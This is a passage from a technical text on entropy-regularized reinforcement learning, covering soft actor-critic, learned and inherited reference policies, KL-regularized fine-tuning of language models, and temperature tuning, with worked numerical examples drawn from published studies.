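Soft actor-critic is soft policy iteration with neural networks and incomplete steps. The critic, a Q-network, estimates the free energy of the current policy. The actor, a policy network, moves toward the Boltzmann policy for the critic's estimates. The version described above also trained a network for V, but *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) found it unnecessary. The simpler version is now standard.

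The agent acts by sampling from its current policy and stores every transition in a replay buffer, a memory of up to a million transitions. For each update it draws a batch of 256 at random. For each one, it samples a fresh action a′ from the current policy in the next state and forms the target

y = r + γ [min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)) − α ln π(a′|s′)]

Training then adjusts each critic to reduce the squared difference between its Q(s,a) and y. The Q₁ and Q₂ in the target are slowly changing copies of the two critics. Each update moves the copies' parameters 0.5% of the way toward the critics' parameters, because a fast-changing target makes training unstable.

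The expression in square brackets is a one-sample estimate of the policy's free energy in the next state, in entropy form. Suppose the reward is 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2, the critics' estimates are 10 and 9.6, and the sampled action has a density of 2.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × (9.6 − 0.2 × ln 2.5) = 10.32. If actions range from −1 to 1, the uniform reference has a density of 0.5, so the KL form uses ln(2.5/0.5) in place of ln 2.5 and gives 10.19.

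The gap widens with the number of action dimensions. For a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied rewards by 10 in their first paper, which is equivalent to setting α = 0.1. The entropy form then adds 0.1 × 21 × ln 2 = 1.46 units of the original reward at each step relative to the KL form. Because a fall ends the episode, this is a sizable extra incentive to stay upright.

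Taking the smaller of the two critics' estimates counteracts overestimation, which arises because the actor is trained to favor actions with high estimates. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the algorithm could learn even the humanoid task with a single critic, but that it learned much faster with two.

The actor minimizes the average, over stored states and its own sampled actions, of

α ln π(a|s) − Q(s,a)

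This is the negative of the one-step free energy in its entropy form. By the identity used in the proof above, it equals α times the divergence of π from the Boltzmann policy, minus α ln Z. The last term does not depend on the actor, so the agent can do the projection without computing Z. To get a gradient, the actor computes its action as a function of the state and random noise, and the critic's gradient with respect to that action then gives the direction in which to shift the action. The noise is Gaussian, and a hyperbolic tangent keeps the action between −1 and 1, which requires a correction to the density.

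In the second paper, the agent also adjusts α during training so that the average entropy stays near a target.

### Where the free-energy reading is only approximate

The actor's distribution usually has one peak, but the Boltzmann policy may have several. If a car can pass a pillar equally well on the left or the right, the Boltzmann policy has two peaks. The divergence heavily penalizes an actor that puts probability on steering into the pillar, so the best Gaussian covers only one side. If the peaks are well separated and bell-shaped, the divergence is ln 2 and the actor's free energy is α ln 2 lower than the Boltzmann policy's, or 0.139 lower at α = 0.2.

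This limit comes from the car's network, not from the price of information. The information cost of the two-sided policy is ln 2 nats lower than that of the one-sided policy, and the car would choose the two-sided policy if its network could represent it. Because it can't, the car uses the one-sided policy, which is more precise than necessary.

Replay introduces a different discrepancy, because the actor's loss averages over states in the buffer, many of which were visited by older policies. If the network could fit each state separately, the buffer's weighting of states wouldn't matter. But a network of limited size has to compromise between states, and it may lose accuracy in states the agent now visits often in order to fit states it no longer visits. The weighting also affects the reading of α as the multiplier on an average information budget, because the average information cost over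 the buffer can differ from the cost the agent incurs as it acts.

The discounting also differs slightly from the theory. Haarnoja and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind discount later rewards but give later states full weight in training. The corresponding objective sums the discounted free energy from every state the agent visits, not just from the starting state.

Finally, the smaller of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, warn that this underestimation can be considerable. They propose a single critic that learns the whole distribution of returns, including the entropy terms, and show that this also reduces overestimation. In either design, the critic's output is a deliberately corrected estimate, not the exact free energy of the policy.

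### Entropy in evaluation and in improvement

Soft actor-critic uses entropy in the actor's loss, where it keeps the present choice random, and in the critic's target, where it raises the value of states from which the agent can act randomly later without losing much reward. Many other algorithms use entropy only in the actor's loss. Two of the best known are A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjust a policy directly in the direction that increases the return. Both add a bonus for the policy's present entropy, but the returns they estimate contain only rewards.

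Schulman and colleagues describe the information cost as a penalty for "mental effort". An agent with the one-step bonus counts the effort of its present decision but not the effort that decision will require later. Its learning settles when the policy in each state is the Boltzmann policy for that policy's own ordinary Q-function, which leaves out future information costs.

In the cleaning robot's problem, this agent leaves the dock 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the regularized optimum. Its expected reward from the dock is higher, at 2.75 against 2.66, but its free energy is lower, at 2.20 against 2.22. Its policy does not maximize reward either, since always leaving the dock and staying on the floor would bring a reward of 3. If the entropy coefficient in A3C or PPO is read as the weight on an information cost, the agent incurs that cost without planning for it.

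Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of α. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions on Atari games using a synchronous variant of A3C. Putting the entropy into the returns gave the same or possibly better results, although they had tuned the settings for the one-step version. But with α = 0.01 and at most 18 actions in an Atari game, the information cost never exceeds 0.029 per step, so a large difference would have been surprising. Later experiments that remove entropy only from the critic's target are a more direct test.

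### Soft Q-learning as a policy gradient method

Learning values and adjusting a policy directly look like different approaches, but with an information cost they nearly coincide. Schulman and colleagues start from the fact that a soft Q-function contains both a value and a policy:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s))

Here V is the soft value computed from Q, and π is the Boltzmann policy. Changing Q therefore changes both. For a single decision with reward r, and with actions drawn from π, the average gradient of the squared error ½(Q − r)² is

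−α ∇F(π) + (V − F(π)) ∇V

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Gradient descent on this error moves the policy toward higher free energy, exactly as a policy gradient method would, and moves V toward the policy's free energy. Schulman and colleagues extend the result to many steps.

Richemond and Maginnis use the variational formula for free energy to derive a weaker equivalence, in which the two methods agree on average once training has reached the optimum. The result of Schulman and colleagues covers each update during training, but it requires actions to come from the current policy, so it doesn't carry over directly to Q-learning from a replay buffer.

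It also fixes the relative weight of the two terms. The value term has 1/α times the weight of the policy term, or 100 times at α = 0.01, while the usual weight in the synchronous variant of A3C is 0.5. Training with a weight of 100 was unstable for both methods. After rescaling, soft Q-learning closely matched the learning curves of the policy gradient method, without the slow-moving target network and random exploration that Q-learning normally needs. In the bounded-rationality reading, both families of algorithm therefore maximize the same free energy, provided that the policy gradient method counts future information costs.

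### Changing the critic and keeping the objective

Soft policy iteration does not prescribe how the critic should estimate the free energy. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, November 2026) compared six alternatives to the standard critic in about 27,000 training runs, on seven tasks with discrete actions and seven with continuous ones, including simulated walking robots. Every variant kept the same policy objective, reward plus entropy, so the study compares ways of solving the regularized problem and provides no evidence on whether the entropy term itself helps.

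One change, learning soft advantages, improved neither the returns nor robustness to the choice of settings. A soft advantage is the amount by which an action's soft Q-value exceeds the policy's average in that state. A critic that learns these differences directly might be expected to be more accurate, since they are all the actor needs. Adding a constant to all Q-values in a state leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged.

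Kleuker and colleagues also changed the critic's target. The standard target uses one observed reward and then the critic's own estimate. They instead used a λ-return, which averages targets that use one, two, three and more observed rewards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step. Their version includes the entropy at each state along the way. They trained these critics either on fresh experience or on stretches of experience from a replay buffer.

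The replayed version clearly performed best on continuous tasks. It had the largest share of well-performing settings at every threshold and the highest peak score on five of the seven tasks. With a single setting for all seven, it lost 14 percent of its peak, compared with 18 percent for standard soft actor-critic and 38 percent for PPO. On discrete tasks, no variant clearly beat the standard critic, and those trained only on fresh experience fell about a third short of its peak score. Combining λ-returns with soft advantages did not improve performance.

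This result fits poorly with a strict free-energy reading. The one-step target is valid for old data because it samples a fresh action from the current policy in the next state. A longer target follows actions chosen by an older policy, so it is a biased estimate of the current policy's free energy. Kleuker and colleagues deliberately left this bias uncorrected. Earlier researchers had found that the intermediate entropy terms destabilized training and kept only the last entropy term, but training was stable here with all of them included.

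Within the ranges Kleuker and colleagues tried, neither a larger λ nor a longer stretch of experience improved the scores, and replay did better than fresh experience even at equal length. But the replayed version also used larger batches and a different update schedule, so they attribute the gain to the combination. They also centered the range of settings on a configuration tuned for standard soft actor-critic, which puts the new variants at a disadvantage. This makes the success of the replayed critic more convincing and the failure of soft advantages somewhat less so.

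## Choosing the reference policy: uniform, learned or inherited

A uniform reference policy needs no data and rules out no action. But it penalizes the agent for avoiding an action that is useless in every state, even though avoiding it takes no knowledge of the state. A learned reference follows the agent's own average behavior, which removes that penalty. An inherited reference comes from a source such as earlier tasks, human demonstrations or a pretrained model. It can save the agent much trial and error if the old knowledge fits the new task.

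### Two parts of the information cost

Let p(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and let the reference ρ(a) be the same in every state. The marginal policy is the agent's average behavior:

m(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s)

The log-ratio in the information cost splits into two parts:

ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a)) = ln(π(a|s)/m(a)) + ln(m(a)/ρ(a))

Averaging both sides over states and actions gives

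average KL(π(·|s)‖ρ) = I(S;A) + KL(m‖ρ)

The first term on the right is the policy complexity, the mutual information between states and actions. It measures how much an observer learns about the state from seeing only the action. The second term is the distance between the agent's average behavior and the reference. It would be the same for an agent that ignored the state but had the same average behavior.

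Suppose there are two equally likely states and four actions, and the agent always takes the best action. The costs in bits are then:

| | Same action best in both states | Different actions best |
|---|---|---|
| Cost under a uniform reference | 2 | 2 |
| Policy complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Distance of the marginal policy from uniform | 2 | 1 |

Under the uniform reference, both agents have the same information cost, log₂ 4 = 2 bits, although the first could act without observing the state. The second has to tell two states apart, which takes 1 bit.

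Only the second term of the identity contains ρ, and it is zero only if ρ = m. The fixed reference with the lowest information cost is therefore the marginal policy, and an agent that uses it maximizes expected reward minus α times its policy complexity. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory poses the same problem for lossy compression, where the goal is to transmit as few bits as possible while keeping the average error below a limit. Here the state is the message, the action is the decoded output, and lost reward is the error. Economists call the same model "rational inattention".

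### What a learned reference changes

In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) consider two equally likely tasks. Action A has a reward of 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, and action B has the reverse. Action C has a reward of 0.7 in both, and action D is worthless in both. The table compares the optimal policy in the first task under each reference policy. The results for the second task are the same with A and B swapped.

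| α | Reference | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Expected reward | Average information cost (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uniform | 0.40, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 1 | learned | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | uniform | 0.55, 0.07, 0.30, 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | learned | 0.88, 0.12, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

At α = 0.5 the two agents use nearly the same amount of information, but the one with the learned reference earns more reward because it uses all of its information to tell the tasks apart. At α = 1 that agent stops distinguishing the tasks and always takes the compromise, action C. The switch happens abruptly near α = 0.55. Genewein and Braun regard such behavior as abstraction, in which an agent with little capacity treats different situations as the same.

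When the information cost is very high, an agent with a uniform reference acts at random, whereas one with a learned reference takes whichever action is best on average across states.

Uniform and learned references also break ties differently. In another example from Genewein and Braun, the actions are patterns of colored cells on a three-by-three grid. One task accepts any of the 126 patterns with four colored cells. For another task, the best patterns are nine of those 126. With a uniform reference, the agent would spread its choices over all 126 in the first task. With a learned reference, it uses only the nine, because they work for both tasks, so it doesn't need to know which one it faces.

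### Computing the learned reference

The best policy depends on the reference, and the best reference depends on the policy. For a single decision, alternating between them solves the problem:

1. Given ρ, set π to the Boltzmann policy in every state.
2. Given π, set ρ to the marginal policy, and repeat.

This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory. Neither step can lower the free energy, because each optimizes one distribution while the other stays fixed. In the example with α = 1, the reference probability of the compromise action starts at 0.25, rises to 0.30 after one round and 0.34 after two, and passes 0.99 after 67 rounds.

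Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) prove in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that the gap between the free energy and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/M after M rounds. If the agent starts from a uniform policy, the gap is at most α ln|A|/M. For four actions and α = 1, the gap is at most 0.014 after a hundred rounds.

Sequential problems are harder for two reasons. With a fixed reference, the soft Bellman equation lets the agent update each state separately. But the marginal policy depends on what the agent does in every state, so a change in one state alters the information cost of acting in all the others. The weights p(s) also depend on the policy, because the policy determines which states the agent visits.

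This can go wrong for the cleaning robot from the previous section. If it has only ever stayed at its dock, its marginal policy gives "stay" a probability of one, and with that reference the robot can never leave. The policy and reference match exactly, but the robot collects a total of 2 when it could collect 3. The average never includes the floor because the robot never goes there.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid the second difficulty by computing the marginal policy over a fixed distribution of states that doesn't depend on the policy. Their proof covers one application of the Bellman operator, with next-state values held constant. They do not prove that repeated applications converge, although repeated applications did converge in a 16 × 16 grid world.

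### Experiments with learned references

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) presents a Q-learning agent that keeps a running average of its own policy and uses it as the reference. When the agent explores, it also draws actions from this average rather than uniformly, as in ordinary Q-learning.

The first tests of the learned reference used two grid worlds, with ten runs each. In a corridor of 3 × 20 cells with the goal at the right-hand end, the agent with the learned reference clearly beat both ordinary Q-learning and soft Q-learning with a uniform reference. The corridor is the ideal case for a learned reference, because one action is right almost everywhere. In an 8 × 8 world where the agent has to move left exactly once, it did about as well as the others. The weight on the information cost fell toward zero during training,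 as in G-learning, so these tests mainly measure learning speed.

The larger test compared the learned-reference agent with a standard deep Q-network (DQN) and soft Q-learning with a uniform reference on 19 Atari games, with 50 million steps of play per game. Scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and a human player at 100. By the end of training, the learned-reference agent's median score was about 30 percent higher than soft Q-learning's and 50 percent higher than DQN's. It reached soft Q-learning's final level in about half as many steps.

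| | DQN | Soft Q-learning | Learned reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, best snapshot (%) | 356 | 389 | 413 |
| Games in which it was best | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Up N Down (%) | 183 | 231 | 394 |
| Bank Heist (%) | 97 | 95 | 166 |
| Riverraid (%) | 77 | 109 | 76 |
| Alien (%) | 102 | 51 | 40 |

The learned reference did worse than the uniform one in seven of the 19 games. The table uses each agent's best performance during training, a measure that Grau-Moya and colleagues describe as not very robust. To check whether the gain came only from better exploration, they gave soft Q-learning the same exploration scheme on eight of the games. This helped slightly but did not close the gap, so the learned reference seems to help mainly through the value estimates.

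Leibfried and Grau-Moya tested the idea on continuous actions, where the agent can't count how often it takes each one. Their only change to soft actor-critic was to add a network that learns the distribution of recent actions from a replay buffer. They ran both versions ten times on each of eight simulated robot tasks. The learned reference was consistently better on the simpler tasks. Results on the harder ones were mixed, with a large gain on Ant, a four-legged walker, though reward fell sharply late in training in one of the ten Ant runs. Judged by the best reward so far, the learned reference clearly improved on soft actor-critic in five of the eight tasks. Leibfried and Grau-Moya suggest that it may fail elsewhere because it pulls the agent toward its past actions, which may not be the good ones.

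### Rare and untried actions

A learned reference can remove an action that the agent occasionally needs, even when the agent knows every value exactly. Suppose a driving agent with α = 1 can carry on or brake hard. Braking is better by 4 units of reward in one state in a hundred and worse by 1 in the rest. With a uniform reference, the agent brakes 98 percent of the time when braking is better and 27 percent of the time when it is worse, whereas with the learned reference it never brakes.

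The agent never brakes because it drops any action for which the average over states of exp(advantage/α) is below one, where the advantage is measured against what the agent would otherwise do. For braking, the average is 0.01 × e⁴ + 0.99 × e⁻¹ = 0.91. The agent would keep braking as an option only if braking's advantage in the rare state were above about 4.15. Never braking is the correct solution of the regularized problem, so a designer who finds it unacceptable has to change α, the rewards or the reference policy.

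The danger is greater during learning, because the agent's estimates may be wrong. If an action looks bad after a few unlucky tries, its reference probability falls, so the agent tries it less often and has fewer chances to correct the mistake. If the probability reaches zero, the alternating algorithm can't raise it again. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the case of an action that is useful only once and usually brings a penalty, and they propose mixing some uniform exploration into the agent's behavior.

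The same mixture also works for the reference. If the reference is 95 percent marginal policy and 5 percent uniform, its average information cost exceeds the policy complexity by at most −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats. With four actions, the information cost of any one action is then at most ln(4/0.05) = 4.4 nats. This safeguard seems worth the small increase in average information cost for any agent that learns its reference while it is still exploring.

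### References inherited from other tasks

An agent that faces many related tasks can learn one reference for all of them. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* gives each task its own policy and trains a shared reference, one that does not take the task as input, to imitate these policies. The best such reference is a mixture of the task policies, weighted by how probable each task is given the events so far. This is the marginal policy again, averaged over tasks as well as states.

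The designer also decides what the reference can observe. A reference that observes everything can copy the policy exactly, so the information cost falls to zero and doesn't constrain the policy. If the reference observes only part of the state, the first term of the identity becomes the information that the actions carry about the hidden part. For instance, if the reference senses a robot's joints but not its destination, steering adds to the information cost but walking doesn't. When a simulated humanoid chased a series of targets, the information cost was low while it walked and rose sharply each time a new target appeared.

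In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to push a box to one place and then walk to another. Most agents learned to walk to the target but never discovered the reward for moving the box. Agents with a shared reference did better, and those whose reference observed the robot's own body and the box, but not the targets, learned fastest. A reference that observed everything helped less. The comparison agents had an ordinary entropy bonus, so the experiment is a fair test of a learned reference against a uniform one.

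The references also transferred to new tasks. In a navigation problem, agents first learned to visit targets in random sequences, with some orders more likely than others. They then learned one particular sequence. Reusing the reference from the first stage made learning considerably faster, and the gain was larger if the reference had a memory and could predict which target usually came next.

A reference with the wrong shape can bias the agent toward bad actions. Suppose the right action is −1 or +1, depending on a light that isn't an input to the reference. A Gaussian reference has to cover both actions, so it centers on 0, which is never a good action.

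A reference policy can also be learned from expert demonstrations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate experts and used them as reference policies. The networks' variance was reasonable near the demonstrated states but collapsed almost to zero elsewhere, where they had no data.

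For two Gaussians, the information cost includes the squared distance between the means divided by twice the reference's variance. If the means are 0.5 apart, this term is 0.5 nats when the reference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 50 nats when it has a standard deviation of 0.05. A narrow reference therefore penalizes the agent heavily for departing from it, even where its guess is unreliable, and Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. Setting a minimum variance limits the penalty but still pulls the agent toward bad guesses. Using a Gaussian process as the reference, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, removed the problem and clearly outperformed earlier methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

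### Fine-tuning language models

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. A uniform reference makes little sense for such a policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a policy that is certain of its next token has an information cost of 11.5 nats relative to a uniform reference, and the model would incur most of that merely for writing recognizable language. Developers who fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning usually use the pretrained model as the reference instead, so that the tuned model keeps its fluency and other skills. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adds a theoretical reason for models that learn from human preferences. The information cost keeps the policy near the reference, so the training data need to cover only the region around it.

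Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The regularized optimum multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/α), which is about 22,000 at α = 0.1. If the reference answers a question correctly one time in ten, the optimum does so 99.96 percent of the time, but if the reference is right one time in a million, the optimum is right only 2 percent of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a penalty on the whole distribution always leaves such a gap from perfect accuracy when the reference is imperfect. The formula implies that the gap matters mainly for questions that the reference almost never gets right.

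Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, make the stronger claim that the tuned model is limited to answers the reference can already give, because the optimal policy never uses an answer that the reference rules out. Adding an entropy bonus doesn't help, because it only flattens the reference by raising its probabilities to a power below one, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged. But a language model gives every token some probability, so the question is how rare an answer can be before training fails to find it.

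Their own data support a milder conclusion. They gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models tuned with the usual penalty solved between 12.5 and 25 percent of the problems that the pretrained model had never solved. When they reversed the KL divergence and flattened the reference where rewards were low, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 35 percent of such problems in one year tested and 48 percent in the other, compared with 25 and 17 percent under the usual penalty. A smaller model gained less. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a few problems account for much of the difference.

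Some systems that appear to penalize the information cost penalize something else. Computing the exact divergence over all possible answers is infeasible, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this on mathematics problems. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding it directly to the training loss gives a gradient that averages zero, which adds noise but no penalty. The version in GRPO, a popular training algorithm, in effect penalizes the reversed divergence, from the reference to the policy, at each token.

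The correct version performed best. For one model, its scores averaged 6 percent higher than those of GRPO's version on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college science questions; for a second model, they were 16 and 4 percent higher. With either version, a larger weight on the penalty lowered accuracy. But the penalty helped when training used answers from older copies of the model, a common way to save time. Some of these runs were unstable without it, although regularly replacing the reference with a newer copy of the model can remove that difference.

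Results on long training runs are less encouraging. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model until its score on unseen problems peaked, then continued training with that best version as the reference. Without a penalty, the score fell at once, even though the training reward kept rising. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a weight of 1 prevented it but stopped all progress. Using the original pretrained model as the reference made the score drop rapidly.

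Their explanation is that the information cost does little to stop a policy from abandoning good alternatives. If the reference divides its answers equally between two methods, a policy that uses just one of them incurs an information cost of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for the whole answer, however long it is. When Huang and colleagues replaced the information cost with correct answers drawn from the reference and mixed into each training batch, the score kept improving.

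*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* instead penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. The model can then become more accurate without penalty, but is penalized if it drops some of the correct methods it knew. In the paper's experiments, this balanced new and old skills better than penalties on the whole distribution. It would be an odd model of bounded rationality, because it exempts the step that takes effort, getting from wrong answers to right ones. The paper uses the information cost as a means of preserving skills.

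Several of these methods also replace the reference during training. Ortega's note *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2024) describes the simplest version. The model samples answers and accepts or rejects them as in Ortega's earlier search simulation, at a temperature high enough that it rejects few. It is then trained on the accepted answers, and the trained model becomes the next reference.

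Replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round changes what the information penalty limits. One exact round at temperature α multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/α), up to normalization, where r is the answer's reward. After n rounds the factor is exp(nr/α), which gives the regularized optimum for the original reference at temperature α/n. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty. The penalty then limits the size of each step, and the distance from the original model depends on how many rounds the developer runs.

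## Setting the temperature or the information budget

The temperature or the information budget determines how far the agent can move from its reference policy. A designer can fix the temperature α, the reward penalty per nat of information, and let the agent use more nats as long as each adds at least α to expected reward. Or the designer can fix a budget in nats and adjust α until the agent stays within it.

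### From a budget to a price

Every budget that limits the agent has a matching price, as a cap of 0.2662 nats matched α = 0.5 in the example with three actions. To find the price for a budget K, let V(α) be the soft value at temperature α and define

D(α) = V(α) + αK

A policy within the budget has an information cost of at most K, so its reward is at most its free energy plus αK. Its free energy is at most V(α), so for every α, D(α) = V(α) + αK is an upper limit on the reward of any policy within the budget. The agent can reach the lowest of these limits. For the budget of 0.2662 nats, D is 0.917 at α = 0.1, 0.788 at α = 0.5 and 0.848 at α = 1. The lowest value, 0.788, is the expected reward of the Boltzmann policy at α = 0.5. Minimizing D over α is the dual of maximizing reward over the policies within the budget.

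The slope of D at α is K minus the information cost of the Boltzmann policy at α. An algorithm can therefore find the right α by raising it when the information cost exceeds K and lowering it when the information cost falls below K.

### Temperature and reward scale

If we multiply every reward and α by the same constant c, the old values multiplied by c solve the new soft Bellman equation. Every ratio Q/α therefore stays the same, and so do the policy and its information cost. If the cleaning robot receives rewards of 10 and 30 instead of 1 and 3, and α is 10 instead of 1, it still leaves its dock 55 percent of the time.

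Pitis concludes that calling a temperature "right" is meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. When developers fine-tune a language model, searching over both the reward scale and the weight on the KL penalty is redundant, because only the ratio of the two affects the optimal policy.

The original soft actor-critic had no separate α and instead multiplied the rewards by a constant equal to 1/α. Haarnoja and colleagues varied this multiplier on the four-legged Ant. With a small multiplier, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the rewards. With a large one, the agent learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it explored too little. In practice, the multiplier was the only setting they had to tune for each task. They used 5 for Ant and three other walking or running robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of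 a humanoid, which correspond to α = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. An α of 0.05 on the humanoid doesn't make the agent four times less limited than an α of 0.2 on Ant, because the two tasks have different reward scales.

Q-values often change greatly in scale even within a single training run as the policy improves, so an α that suits the start of training may be far off later. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives this as the reason to avoid a fixed α.

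### Automatic tuning

In their second paper on soft actor-critic, Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the fixed temperature with a constraint. The agent maximizes expected reward while keeping its average entropy at or above a target H̄. If each of the d action dimensions ranges from −1 to 1, the information cost relative to a uniform reference is d ln 2 minus the entropy. The constraint therefore limits the average information cost to a budget of d ln 2 − H̄.

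The algorithm learns α by gradient descent on

J(α) = E[−α ln π(a|s) − α H̄] = α (H − H̄)

where H is the average entropy of the current policy over a batch of states. Suppose the target is −6. If the average entropy is −4, the slope of J is 2 and α falls. If the average entropy is −9, the slope is −3 and α rises, which makes randomness more valuable to both the actor and the critic. This is the same trial-and-error rule as for D, with entropy in place of information cost.

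Haarnoja and colleagues set a minimum for the policy's average entropy, rather than its entropy in each state, because they want the agent to explore where the best action is uncertain and to act precisely where it is clear. They set no upper limit because the policy with the highest reward needs no randomness, so they expect average entropy to fall to the minimum.

"Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications" works backward from the last decision to derive a separate temperature α for each time step, but its algorithm uses one α for all steps. The algorithm also takes only one gradient step on the policy before each adjustment of α, although the theory calls for the best policy at the current α. Proofs that such shortcuts converge assume convexity, which neural networks lack.

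The shortcuts seem to do little harm. Over five runs per task, automatic tuning worked well on all the simulated robots that Haarnoja and colleagues tried, without the per-task search that a fixed α had needed. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that it consistently beat fixed values. However, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) applied it to tasks that demand precise control, on which soft actor-critic had failed, and found that results improved on some of them but the algorithm still did not surpass PPO.

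### The usual target in nats

The usual target is −dim(A), minus the number of action dimensions. Haarnoja and colleagues list it among their training settings, next to the learning rate and the batch size. For one dimension from −1 to 1, a target of −1 allows an information cost of

ln 2 + 1 = 1.69 nats, or 2.44 bits

per dimension and step. An agent that chose uniformly from an interval covering 18 percent of the range would use exactly this much. So would a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of about 0.09, if its mean is near the middle of the range.

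HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six action dimensions, gets a budget of 10.2 nats (14.7 bits) per step, enough to single out one part in 26,000 of its action space. A humanoid with 17 action dimensions gets 28.8 nats (41.5 bits), or one part in about three trillion. The agent can distribute this budget unevenly across both joints and states. *FastDSAC* (2026) moves randomness onto redundant joints and keeps the critical ones nearly deterministic.

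Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, instead set the target entropy to that of a policy that fills a fifth or a tenth of the action range. The table assumes that every action runs from −1 to 1.

| Target entropy per dimension | Used in | Budget per dimension, nats (bits) | Equivalent share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *FastDSAC*; walking in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* | 0.69 (1.00) | 50% |
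| −0.5 | whole-body tracking in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* | 1.19 (1.72) | 30% |
| −0.92 | robot-arm tasks of Yu and colleagues | 1.61 (2.32) | 20% |
| −1 | Haarnoja and colleagues | 1.69 (2.44) | 18% |
| −1.61 | two-legged walkers of Yu and colleagues | 2.30 (3.32) | 10% |

It is hard to read these numbers as limits on a resource. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* justifies its two targets, one for walking and one for tracking, by what "works best in practice", but the robot has the same processor for both tasks. The budget also applies per step, so a controller that acts 50 times a second may use five times as many nats per second as one that acts 10 times. It depends on the units of the action too. If a motor command runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and the algorithm measures entropy in those units, a target of −1 allows only 0.78 nats.

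*FlashSAC* (2026) and *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) both specify a target standard deviation instead, so that one setting carries over between robots or tasks. This target is easier to interpret, but the designer is still choosing how much to explore. A designer who wanted a resource limit could derive one from the motor's precision. If a motor can place a command only within an interval covering 5 percent of its range, the budget is ln 20 = 3.0 nats and the target entropy is −2.3.

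With discrete actions, programmers usually set the target entropy to a fraction of its maximum, ln|A|. *Target entropy in discrete SAC Implementation*, a forum post for users of the Ray software library, questions a default fraction of 0.98. With two actions, this default leaves an information budget of 0.014 nats. An agent that used this budget evenly across states would pick the better action only 58 percent of the time.

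*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) found that a fraction of 0.5 of the maximum entropy worked in its standard environments but failed in a shooting task with 300 actions. Half of ln 300 is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 17 actions, but only a few shots are good at any moment. The task needed a fraction of 0.1 or 0.2, which corresponds to about two or three equally likely actions. Hitting a target also left fewer good actions, and so less entropy to collect, which gave the agent a reason not to make progress.

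### A budget for the whole trajectory

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, object to the standard tuning rule on two grounds. The critic's target contains α, so it shifts whenever α changes, which destabilizes learning. The rule also depends only on the policy's entropy at the current step, not on its entropy at later steps.

They train two critics. A reward critic estimates future reward alone, and an entropy critic estimates the discounted sum of future entropy, starting from the next step. Neither contains α, which enters only when the actor combines them:

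Q_reward(s,a) + α [Q_entropy(s,a) − ln π(a|s)]

The expression in square brackets estimates the entropy of the whole trajectory from s onward. The algorithm lowers α when this sum is above a budget and raises it when the sum is below. The budget is k H̄/(1 − γ), where H̄ is the usual target of −dim(A) and k is a scaling factor. With γ = 0.99 and k = 1, the budget for Ant, which has eight action dimensions, is −800, equivalent to a discounted total of 1,354 nats of information. The separate critics suit the bounded-rationality reading because they keep reward and information apart, so one could state an agent's future information cost in nats without knowing α.

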